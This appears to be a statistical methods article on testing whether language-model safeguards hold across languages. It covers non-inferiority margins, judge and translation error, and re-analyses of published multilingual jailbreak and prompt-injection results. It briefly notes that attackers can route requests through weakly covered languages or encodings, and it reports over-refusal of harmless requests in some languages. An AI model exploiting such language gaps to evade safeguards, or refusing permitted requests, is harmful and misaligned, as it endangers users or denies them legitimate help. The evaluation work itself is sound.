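Developers often want to report that a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. A non-significant gap does not show this, because a small enough study can miss even a large gap. With five prompts per condition, for example, the exact McNemar test would find no significant difference even if the model refused all five in English and none in Swahili.

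Larger tests have the same problem. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout 63% of them (± 10 points), compared with 74% (± 9 points) for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic accurately calls this a "non-statistically significant regression". But if the two margins are independent 95% intervals, the true change could be anything from a 2-point improvement to a 24-point drop, so the test doesn't show that the new model is as safe as the old one.

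### Reversing the burden of proof

To show that a condition is as safe as the baseline, the evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large, and the evaluator must use the data to reject it.

The method comes from medicine, where a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one may only have to work about as well. Trials that test this are called non-inferiority trials, and Fleming (2007) describes their aim as ruling out that the new treatment is "unacceptably worse". The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) explains when drug makers in the US may rely on them. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and then calculating a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference. The whole interval must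 lie on the acceptable side of the margin. In a safety evaluation, the upper limit of the interval for the gap must therefore be below the margin.

Equivalence is the two-sided version, in which the interval must lie between minus and plus the margin. Non-inferiority is usually enough for harmful requests, since refusing more of them in Swahili than in English is not a safety problem. Equivalence is more useful for harmless requests, if the developer wants to show that the model treats speakers of both languages alike.

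In a non-inferiority test, a false positive means declaring an unsafe condition safe. If the true gap equals the margin, this happens about 2.5% of the time, and less often if the gap is larger. With a small sample, the confidence interval is wide and the condition usually fails the test, so a developer can no longer get a reassuring result by collecting less data.

### The same gap at 100 and 1,000 prompts

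Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests in English and 94% in French. With 100 prompts, it refuses three prompts only in English and two only in French. With 1,000 prompts, those counts are 30 and 20. The intervals below use the Bonett-Price method.

| Prompts | Exact McNemar p-value | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Within a 5-point margin? | Within a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
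| 100 | 1.00 | −4.1 to 6.1 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | −0.4 to 2.4 | Yes | Not shown |

Neither gap is significant, but only the larger study rules out a 5-point gap. The smaller study is compatible with a French failure rate more than twice the English one.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70,000 harder harmful prompts. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%, each with a margin of error of 0.04 points. Anthropic calls the difference statistically significant, mainly because of the large sample, but found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the responses. If the two errors are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.04 to 0.16 points, so Opus 4.6 would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.2 points.

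### How many prompts a non-inferiority test needs

The sample size formula resembles the one for detecting a gap, except that the denominator uses the distance between the margin $\Delta$ and the true gap $\delta$. With separate prompts in each condition, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(\Delta-\delta)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the expected refusal rates. With shared prompts, $\psi-\delta^2$ replaces the expression in square brackets, where $\psi$ is the share of discordant pairs. The table assumes a 95% baseline. In the paired columns, the model refuses 2% of prompts only in the shifted condition.

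| Margin | True gap | Separate prompts, 80% power | Separate prompts, 90% power | Paired prompts, 80% power | Paired prompts, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | None | 299 | 400 | 126 | 169 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 510 | 683 | 245 | 328 |
| 2 points | None | 1,865 | 2,496 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 8,155 | 10,918 | 3,917 | 5,244 |

When the margin is narrow, the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the true gap. With a 2-point margin, a true gap of 1 point requires at least four times as many prompts as a gap of zero, so an evaluator who plans on no gap will often have too few.

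The 100 prompts in the invented evaluation are too few for either margin. The paired formula gives a condition as safe as English about a 70% chance of passing a 5-point margin. The formula overestimates this chance when there are so few discordant pairs, and an exact calculation with the Bonett-Price interval gives about 59%. To pass a 2-point margin, the model would have to refuse at least two more requests in the shifted condition than in English.

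### Justifying the margin

A wide enough margin makes any condition look as safe as the baseline, so researchers need to justify their margin with reasons that do not depend on the results. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires drug makers to justify their margins on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule fits every case.

The margin should depend partly on how much harm a failure causes. A 5-point margin allows up to five extra failures per 100 harmful requests, which might be tolerable for mildly offensive jokes but hardly for help with a biological weapon. An evaluation that includes both kinds of request needs a separate margin for each, and enough prompts of each kind to test against it.

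Another is expected traffic. If a model receives 10,000 harmful requests a month in French and 200 in Somali, a 2-point margin allows up to 200 extra failures a month in French and four in Somali. This difference may justify a wider margin for Somali, but past traffic is a better guide for harms that ordinary users run into than for deliberate misuse. Attackers who learn that a model is weak in Somali can translate their requests into it.

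When the baseline failure rate is far below 1%, a margin in percentage points can be much too loose. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses in the consumer app was 0.47%, so a 2-point margin would allow a rate of almost 2.5%, more than five times as high. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem in antibiotic trials. The FDA long accepted a 20-point margin when the better drug worked in 70% to 79% of patients, but expected narrower margins at higher success rates.

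A ratio avoids this. The evaluator might require the condition's failure rate to be less than twice the baseline's, and check that the whole interval for the ratio lies below two. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the failure rates, $R$ the largest acceptable ratio and $r$ the true ratio, the number of separate prompts per condition is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left[\frac{1-f_0}{f_0}+\frac{1-f_1}{f_1}\right]}{(\ln R-\ln r)^2}$$

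If two conditions both have a failure rate of 0.47%, showing with 80% power that the ratio of their rates is below two takes about 6,900 prompts per condition. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives fewer than 200. The ratio is the more meaningful standard for a model this safe, but few evaluators could afford that many translations. They may have to settle for a margin in percentage points and state how large a ratio it allows.

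### Claims about all 40 conditions

An evaluator can claim that all 40 shifted conditions are within the margin without correcting for multiple comparisons, as long as they test each condition separately and make the claim only if every one passes. If the claim is false, at least one condition has a gap as large as the margin or larger. That condition has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing its test, so the evaluator has at most that chance of making the false claim.

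The difficulty is getting enough power for every safe condition to pass. If all 40 conditions are as safe as English, and the tests are independent with 90% power each, the chance that all 40 pass is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A shared baseline can produce a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, which raises the chance to about 38%. With 100 prompts per condition and a 5-point margin, each test has only about 59% power, and the chance that all 40 pass is about 5% even with that correlation.

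For an 80% chance that 40 independent tests all pass, each test needs about 99.4% power. With a 5-point margin and no true differences from the baseline, that requires about 770 prompts per condition if the condition and baseline use separate prompts, or 324 if they use the same ones.

If some conditions fail and the evaluator wants to name the ones that passed, the tests do need correction for multiple comparisons. If all 40 true gaps were exactly equal to the margin, one condition would still pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 64% with independent tests. Bonferroni's rule raises the number of separate prompts needed from 299 to about 630 for a 5-point margin, and from 1,865 to about 3,930 for a 2-point margin.

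An evaluator can avoid the correction by testing the languages in an order fixed in advance, for example from most to least spoken, and stopping at the first failure. Every language before that failure counts as within the margin. The drawback is that an early failure ends the testing even if the remaining languages are safe.

### Per-language results in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published harmless-response rates for seven languages in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each rate averages the results with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering.

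| Language | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 97.64% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 97.90% |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 97.53% |
| French | 99.72% | 97.78% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 98.01% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 97.97% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 98.06% |
| All seven | 99.64% (± 0.05%) | 97.84% (± 0.12%) |

Anthropic omitted the error bars for individual languages. For Opus 4.6, it mentions a set of 6,000 handwritten prompts but not how many are harmful. A reader can estimate the sample size from the combined error margins. If these are standard 95% intervals, each model gave roughly 8,000 responses per language, or 4,000 in each mode. The two modes probably used the same prompts, so it is safer to count only 4,000 observations per language.

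For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports "minimal observed differences" between languages. On this estimate, the data support the stronger claim that all six languages would pass a non-inferiority test against English with a 1-point margin. Only Chinese is below English, by 0.11 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The largest gap between any two languages is 0.53 points, between Hindi and Chinese, with an upper limit of about 1.2 points.

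But this applies only to the average over all topics. Anthropic attributes most of the model's drop from Opus 4.6 to requests about illegal drugs, where more than 25% of its responses were inappropriate. If one topic makes up a sixteenth of the prompts, a 16-point gap on that topic moves the overall rate by only 1 point, so the table cannot rule out a gap that large on a single topic.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reports "minimal differences between languages", but here the differences are well beyond chance. The failure rate is 0.89% in English and 0.13% in Arabic. "Minimal" is a fair description of the difference of 0.76 percentage points (interval about 0.4 to 1.1), but not of the ratio, since the English rate is almost seven times the Arabic one. English is the least safe of the seven languages, so the other six pass a non-inferiority test against it with any margin.

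The same card shows why evaluators should set a margin before describing a difference in words. On harmless requests, Opus 4.6 refused 1.09% in Arabic and 0.37% in English, a difference of 0.72 percentage points. Anthropic describes refusal rates as higher in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other languages, but says it did not find this pattern for harmful requests. Yet the difference between Arabic and English was slightly larger for harmful requests, and responses were more cautious in Arabic in both cases.

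The phrase "within the margin of error" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) uses it on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, for a test of 300 legitimate election requests, of which Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The Bonett-Price interval for this difference is −0.8 to 1.5 points, so the result comes close to showing equivalence. Anthropic also uses the phrase for long conversations about child safety, in which Claude Sonnet 5 responded appropriately 88% of the time (± 3 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 92% of the time (± 3 points). The true fall in that test could be as large as 8 points, which would double the rate of inappropriate responses.

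In several later cards, Anthropic combines the languages in its main results for harmful requests, as it did in May 2025. The combined rates are 97.98% for Claude Opus 4.8, 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1. A combined rate can hide a high failure rate in one language. Claude Fable 5.1's 5.33% failure rate could come from a rate of 5.33% in all seven languages, or from 2.5% in six and about 22% in the seventh.

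## Separating judge and translation error from a safety gap

A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias from errors that are more common in one condition than in another. If the judge misreads Swahili refusals or the translator garbles Swahili prompts, collecting more Swahili samples gives a more precise estimate of a gap that still includes those errors.

### A gap made by the judge

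Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in both English and Swahili, and an automated judge catches 90% of the failures in each language. The judge also wrongly flags some refusals as failures, 1% of them in English and 6% in Swahili. The measured failure rates are then

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 5.45\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.06 = 10.2\%$$

The model is equally safe in both languages, but the evaluation shows a gap of 4.75 points. This false gap would be statistically significant about a quarter of the time with 100 separate prompts per language, and about 98% of the time with 1,000.

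Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If $p_j$ is the true failure rate in condition $j$, $\alpha_j$ the share of refusals that the judge wrongly flags and $\beta_j$ the share of failures it misses, the judge shifts the measured rate by

$$b_j = \alpha_j(1-p_j) - \beta_j p_j$$

and it shifts the gap by the difference between the two conditions' values of $b_j$. When failures are rare, wrong flags matter most, because there are so many refusals to flag. If the judge caught only half of the Swahili failures instead of 90%, the measured rate would fall by just 2 points. A judge with the same error rates in both languages can't create a gap, but it does shrink a real one.

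A single accuracy figure doesn't reveal the problem, because the judge in this example is correct about 96% of the time across the two languages combined. Crayton found a similar pattern in a study of whether models make claims about invented films, cities and scientists when a user presses them to. The judge had a high overall score (an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its rate of wrong flags ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting. With only 48 responses for each, that spread could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

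A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. The judge measured a gap of 9.3 points between two of the prompts, while a second model, used as the reference, measured 2.3 points. The difference between these gaps was 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The study shows that the gap depends on which model labels the responses, but it doesn't show which labels are right, because the reference was also a language model.

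### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect on average. If $\tilde p$ is the measured failure rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ (sensitivity) the share of failures that the judge catches and $\mathrm{Sp}$ (specificity) the share of refusals that it labels correctly, the corrected rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\tilde p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

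Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the measured rate in terms of the true rate and solving for the true rate. In the example, the formula gives 0.0445/0.89 = 5% for English and 0.042/0.84 = 5% for Swahili, so the gap disappears.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each language. If the evaluator pools the human labels and uses the average specificity of 96.5% for both languages, the corrected rates are 2.3% and 7.7%. The false gap grows from 4.75 to 5.5 points, because the formula divides the uncorrected error by a number below one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses the same mistake in comparisons between models, where it is worst when the judge is weak. In one case, correcting with shared error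 rates gave high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the correction stays valid when failures are more common in the test data than in the labelled data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Using English labels to correct Swahili results doesn't meet that condition if the judge makes more mistakes in Swahili.

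In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that the judge labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of refusals and failures among the human-labelled ones.

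Suppose that, in each language, the judge labels 1,000 responses and a person labels 100 of them, chosen at random. The table shows the typical result of each analysis when there is no true gap. It uses large-sample formulas and treats the two languages as separate samples.

| Analysis | Estimated gap (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 4.8 | 2.4 to 7.1 |
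| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | 0 | −2.7 to 2.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the human labels | 0 | −6.8 to 6.8 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | −6.0 to 6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | −4.3 to 4.3 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest but wrong. Rogan-Gladen with estimated error rates gives a wider interval than the 100 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the failure rate directly. About 80% of the variance of the Swahili estimate comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags refusals.

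Real corrections have had the same problem. With 48 reference labels per condition, Crayton's correction reduced a measured gap of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, estimated one specificity from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with that estimate were negative.

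### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. The judge labels every response and a person labels a random subset. The judge's labels give a precise but biased failure rate, and the subset shows how large the bias is. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\tilde p_{\text{all}} - \tilde p_{\text{subset}})$$

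where $\bar y$ is the failure rate that the person finds in the subset, the two $\tilde p$ terms are the judge's rates in all responses and in the subset, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Suppose the judge flags 10.2% of the 1,000 Swahili responses. In the subset of 100, the judge flags 11 and the person finds 6 failures. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the estimate is 6 + 10.2 − 11 = 5.2%. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the person's 6%.

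Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels such a design is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels in a condition, $N$ is the number of responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.73 in English and 0.37 in Swahili, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give as precise an estimate as about 290 human labels alone in English and 150 in Swahili.

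### What evalstats tested and recommends

Arawjo built PPI versions of nine standard tests into a free Python package called evalstats. To check them, Arawjo simulated evaluations in which the conditions did not truly differ and the judges had realistic faults, such as a preference for long answers. The corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5%, but tests on the raw judge labels often did not. Arawjo has validated only two of the nine corrected tests, both t-tests, for pass-or-fail labels, which include refusals.

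Many researchers report high agreement between the judge and human raters, then run their tests on the judge's labels alone. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. In Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail labels, tests on the judge's raw labels produced false positives about 37% of the time even with a kappa of 0.81. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect.

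Arawjo also shows the problem in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI judges agreed fairly well with the raters' scores (kappa = 0.66 on a random sample). Yet a test for topic differences in the judges' scores gave p = 0.0002, mainly because the judges scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale. A PPI correction using 30 human labels per topic raised the p-value to 0.31.

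For small samples, Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels per condition and sets the minimum at 15. The evaluator should choose the responses at random, label the same prompts in every condition if the design is paired, and tune the judge on other data. The evaluator should apply the correction even if the judge seems to agree well with the human labels. A judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, but not if it is below about 0.2.

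In the invented evaluation, 30 human labels in each of 41 conditions make 1,230 in total. If $\rho^2$ is 0.4, the 30 human labels and 100 judge labels in a condition give only about as much precision as 42 human labels, so the evaluation has much less power than one would expect from 100 prompts. Rare failures are also a problem, because 30 responses with a 5% failure rate contain no failures about 21% of the time. With the English error rates in the example, the judge and the person would agree on all 30 labels about 65% of the time, and PPI would then treat the judge as perfect. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial labels per condition, one wrong in each direction.

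Another, simpler check is to have a person review every response that the judge flags, which is feasible because failures are rare. That is about 5 per 100 responses in English and 10 per 100 in Swahili, or roughly 400 in the whole grid if the other conditions resemble Swahili. This removes the wrong flags, and both languages then have the same measured failure rate, 4.5%. The evaluator still needs to review a random sample of unflagged responses in each language, in case the judge misses more failures in one than in another.

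### Do judges treat languages alike?

The direct way to check for judge error is to give a judge the same text in several languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) did this with six judges, using English texts and five translations of each. The judges' verdicts were more consistent across languages for violence than for a category of misuse, so a judge that is reliable on one topic may not be on another. Nawal and colleagues tested their judge similarly, by having it rescore responses after translation into English. They also tried a second company's judge, which labelled fewer responses harmful in every language.

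Other studies found no sign of a problem, but their tests were weaker. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge's agreement with a native speaker was nearly the same in English, Korean and Chinese (kappas of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65). However, the study used only about 100 comparisons per language, compared the quality of answers rather than their safety, and covered only languages with plentiful training data. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reports an average kappa of 0.63 across languages from 3,000 human labels, but an average can hide one language in which the judge does badly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that report only pooled agreement or rely on a check done in English. Vij and colleagues avoided the problem by using the human label whenever it disagreed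 with the judge's.

### Gaps that other judges reproduce

When human labels are too expensive, an evaluator can at least check whether a gap remains under a different judge. For example, two Spanish gaps were statistically significant after correction under only one of Zhou and colleagues' judges.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, made this check on a larger scale. They tested models on harmful requests from HarmBench, in 60 languages, and WildGuard, in 44, and used GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the main judge to measure the share of unsafe answers. Two other judges, Llama Guard 4 and Llama-3.3-70B, then labelled a sample of the same responses. The table shows the results for two models before any extra safety training. The rates, with 95% intervals, come from the main judge and the full test. The gaps are the translated rate minus the English rate, in percentage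 points, and weight the responses slightly differently than the rates do.

| Model and test | Unsafe in English | Unsafe, all languages | Gap, main judge | Gap, Llama Guard | Gap, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, HarmBench | 5.5% (4.0 to 7.2) | 10.3% (8.6 to 12.3) | 4.1 | −1.6 | 3.5 |
| Apertus-8B, WildGuard | 5.0% (2.9 to 7.4) | 10.5% (8.4 to 12.9) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 9.9% (7.3 to 12.7) | 15.9% (13.8 to 18.1) | 5.7 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
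| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 10.7% (7.5 to 14.1) | 10.5% (8.6 to 12.5) | −0.2 | −2.8 | 4.0 |

The main judge found a gap in the first three rows. Llama-3.3-70B reproduced the direction of all three, and Llama Guard reproduced two. Neuwinger and colleagues consider Llama Guard's −1.6 too noisy to resolve. In the fourth row, the main judge found almost no gap, while the other two judges found gaps in opposite directions.

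The paper gives no confidence intervals for the gaps, and the sample was small for estimating them. About 2,500 responses to harmful prompts were spread over six model versions, two tests and four language groups. If they were split evenly, each gap would rest on about 52 English responses. At an unsafe rate of 10%, the English rate alone would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The check is therefore better evidence for the direction of the gaps than for their size.

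The judges also disagreed more outside English. On harmful prompts, kappa between the main judge and Llama-3.3-70B was 0.59 in English and 0.40 to 0.44 in the other language groups. In most disagreements, the main judge called an answer unsafe and Llama accepted it. For refusals of harmless prompts, kappa was at least 0.84 in every group. Kappa also depends on how common failures are, so the drop on harmful prompts doesn't prove that the judges make more mistakes in other languages. Still, the judges agree much more on refusals, which is a reason to prefer refusal as the main outcome when comparing languages. Agreement between models can't rule out a mistake that they all make, so it doesn't replace human labels.

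### Translations that lose the harm

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Suppose this happens to 5% of Swahili prompts, and the model rightly answers them all. If it refuses 95% of the rest, the same rate as in English, its Swahili refusal rate is 90.25%, and the 4.75-point gap comes entirely from translation. If the evaluator counts harmful answers instead, the same mistranslations make Swahili look slightly safer than English, because answers to those prompts are harmless.

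Such prompts are hard to eliminate. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts, who together spoke 11 languages, to check their machine-generated prompts, and the experts agreed that 91% of the supposedly harmful ones were harmful.

### Prompts the model cannot read

A model sometimes fails to interpret a prompt and neither refuses nor gives a harmful answer. This is common with encoded prompts. Suppose a model can decode only 60 of 100 prompts in some encoding. It refuses 54 of these, gives harmful answers to 6, and replies to the other 40 with nonsense. In English, it refuses 95 prompts and gives harmful answers to 5.

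| Treatment of the 40 confused replies | Failure rate in the encoding | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 6% | 1 |
| Count as failures | 46% | 41 |
| Exclude | 10% | 5 |
| Report separately | 54% refused, 6% harmful, 40% confused | – |

Counting the confused replies as safe describes the danger from this model today, since an attacker gets 6 harmful answers from 100 attempts. But the resulting failure rate also depends on how many prompts the model understands. If a new version understood every prompt and still refused 90% of them, its failure rate would rise from 6% to 10%, although its safeguards had not changed.

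Counting every non-refusal as a failure treats nonsensical responses as help with a crime, so the 41-point gap mostly measures poor comprehension. Excluding nonsensical responses shows how often the safeguards fail when the model understands the request. That is usually what a developer wants to know, but the estimate rests on only 60 prompts, with a Wilson interval from 4.7% to 20.1%. Reporting the three shares separately is the best default, because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

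The way invalid responses are counted can affect the unsafe rate more than the choice of judge. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled Llama-3-8B's Swahili responses to the MultiJail prompts as 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if invalid responses count as safe, 59% if they are excluded and 72% if they count as unsafe. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the figures are 42%, 55% and 65%. The English responses had an unsafe rate of 3% and none were invalid, so the Swahili responses are far less safe whichever method is used.

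### Excluding prompts changes the comparison

The 60 prompts that the model can read may differ from the other 40. For instance, they may be shorter and blunter, and blunt requests are easier to recognise as harmful. Suppose that in English the model fails on one of those 60 prompts and four of the other 40. The encoding's 10% failure rate is then 5 points above the overall English rate of 5%, but 8.3 points above the English rate of 1.7% on the same 60 prompts. The second gap is the fair one, as it was for the web-page requests of Nawal and colleagues, though it covers only prompts that the model can read in the encoding.

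Neuwinger and colleagues exclude empty, looping and unfinished responses before judging, and report the share that remains. For the larger Apertus model, 85% of the WildGuard responses remained. The model looped on most Amharic prompts, and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that its rates in such languages come from "fewer, non-random responses". Its unsafe rate in Amharic was 9.0%, below its 14.2% average for translated prompts, but the difference may only reflect which prompts it answered.

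With many conditions, the evaluator also has to decide whether to exclude a prompt from every condition or only from those where it is unusable. If 3% of the translations in each of 30 languages are unusable, and the bad ones occur at random and independently across languages, only about 40 of the 100 prompts are usable in every language. Excluding prompts separately for each comparison with English keeps about 97 per comparison, but each language's gap then covers a slightly different set of requests.

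## Reported cross-lingual gaps checked against their noise

Published gaps between English and other languages range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 90. To judge a gap, a reader needs the number of prompts, an interval for the gap, and the number of comparisons it was picked from. A gap is outside noise if its interval still excludes zero after correcting for those comparisons, and within noise if chance could easily produce it. It is undecidable if the answer depends on unpublished data, usually the discordant counts.

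The intervals, p-values and verdicts in this section are new calculations from published figures, unless the text attributes them to a study. They use the Bonett-Price interval where the discordant counts are known or can be bounded, and an unpaired interval elsewhere.

### Somali refusals

The gaps in *SomaliBench Eval* are too large for any correction for multiple comparisons to remove. The study tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, with one response to each. The intervals given here are from the study itself.

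| Model | Refusal gap (95% interval) | Refused only in English / only in Somali | Harmful answers in English / Somali | Unclear replies in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 (88 to 98) | 93 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 78 (68 to 87) | 82 / 4 | 17 / 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71 (61 to 80) | 73 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 (31 to 50) | 40 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 30 |

Even the smallest of the four gaps would pass a Bonferroni correction for a billion tests.

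The last two columns show why a clear gap in refusals does not always mean a gap in harmful answers. Most of the Somali replies from three models were unclear, meaning incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Gemma and Llama gave no harmful answers in English, so in every discordant pair the harmful answer is the Somali one. The rate of harmful answers is 10 points higher in Somali for Gemma (interval 3 to 16, p = 0.002) and 12 points higher for Llama (5 to 19, p = 0.0005), and both differences remain significant after correction for four models. Qwen shows no change. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali, and the p-value is at most 0.007 for any possible overlap between its harmful answers in the two languages.

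Even these increases overstate the danger, because when the study's author reread the 30 Somali replies labelled harmful, only nine were coherent Somali. All nine came from Gemma.

A control with 50 harmless Somali prompts suggests that the models' poor Somali is one cause. Llama's replies were on topic for 6% of these prompts and Qwen's for none. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, which is hard to explain as safety behaviour. A difference in labelling may partly explain it, since the author labelled the replies to the harmless prompts and a Claude model labelled most of the replies to the harmful ones. The English prompts also come from well-known public benchmarks, so the models may have been trained on them, which would widen the refusal gap.

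### The ten-language government exercise

Most gaps in the exercise by government institutes are much smaller. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), labelled only as Model A and Model B in the results. The main outcome was the acceptability rate, the share of responses that a human annotator judged safe and relevant. The exercise used 251 prompts for prompt injection, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The results come from one run per language.

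Acceptability averaged 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. With all 699 prompts, the 95% margin for a gap is about 4 points for Model A and 5 for Model B. A 10-point gap is therefore outside that margin, and the average French gap of about 1 point is within it. The averages depend heavily on prompt injection, which makes up more than a third of the prompts and is where most other languages did worst.

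#### Privacy in English

The testers were surprised that English scored below the best other language on privacy, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B. If the rates were close to each model's overall average, at 81% against 89% for Model A and 67% against 81% for Model B, then with 148 separate prompts per language the margins of error on the gaps are about 8 and 10 points. Model A's gap is on the edge of significance (p = 0.05) and Model B's is clearly significant (p = 0.005), but both p-values are valid only if the evaluator had chosen the other language before seeing the scores.

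The best language was selected for its score. Cantonese and Farsi had only 48 of the 148 privacy prompts, so at most seven languages can be compared with English on the full set. If English and those seven languages were equally safe, the best of the seven would still beat English by about 4 points on average for Model A and 5 for Model B. It would lead by 8 points or more about 12% of the time for Model A, and by 14 points or more about 2% of the time for Model B.

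Model A's gap is therefore within noise. Model B's is harder to judge. The testers could have noticed a surprising reversal in any of ten combinations of model and category, which makes the 2% weaker evidence. But both models showed the reversal, and a paired analysis might narrow the interval. We can't settle the result without the discordant counts.

Even a real gap in the labels could come from differences between annotators. Different people labelled different languages, and annotators marked down English privacy replies that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. If the annotators for other languages were more lenient, English would look worse. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, so up to a fifth could come from differences in judgement.

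The French team found a similar reversal of 6 to 8 points on a subset of 36 privacy prompts. That is a difference of two or three prompts, and even three discordant pairs in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25. In Japanese, one model's responses were acceptable on 44 of 48 privacy prompts (91.7%), against 43 (89.6%) in English. A difference of one prompt is no evidence that either language is safer, though the Japanese team reads it as suggesting slightly safer responses in Japanese, while calling for a larger set of prompts.

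#### Prompt injection

The evidence on prompt injection is stronger. The Korean team found 98 cases where an attack succeeded only in Korean and 29 where it succeeded only in English. If these counts cover both models, the gap is about 14 points and the p-value is below one in a billion. The two models received the same prompts, so their results aren't independent. But even if one model's results duplicated the other's, the interval would be about 8 to 20 points.

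The team left out 19 further cases in which Korean looked worse because of the evaluators' judgement rather than the content. Including these cases would have raised the gap by almost 4 points. In one of them, the evaluators did not recognise "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r".

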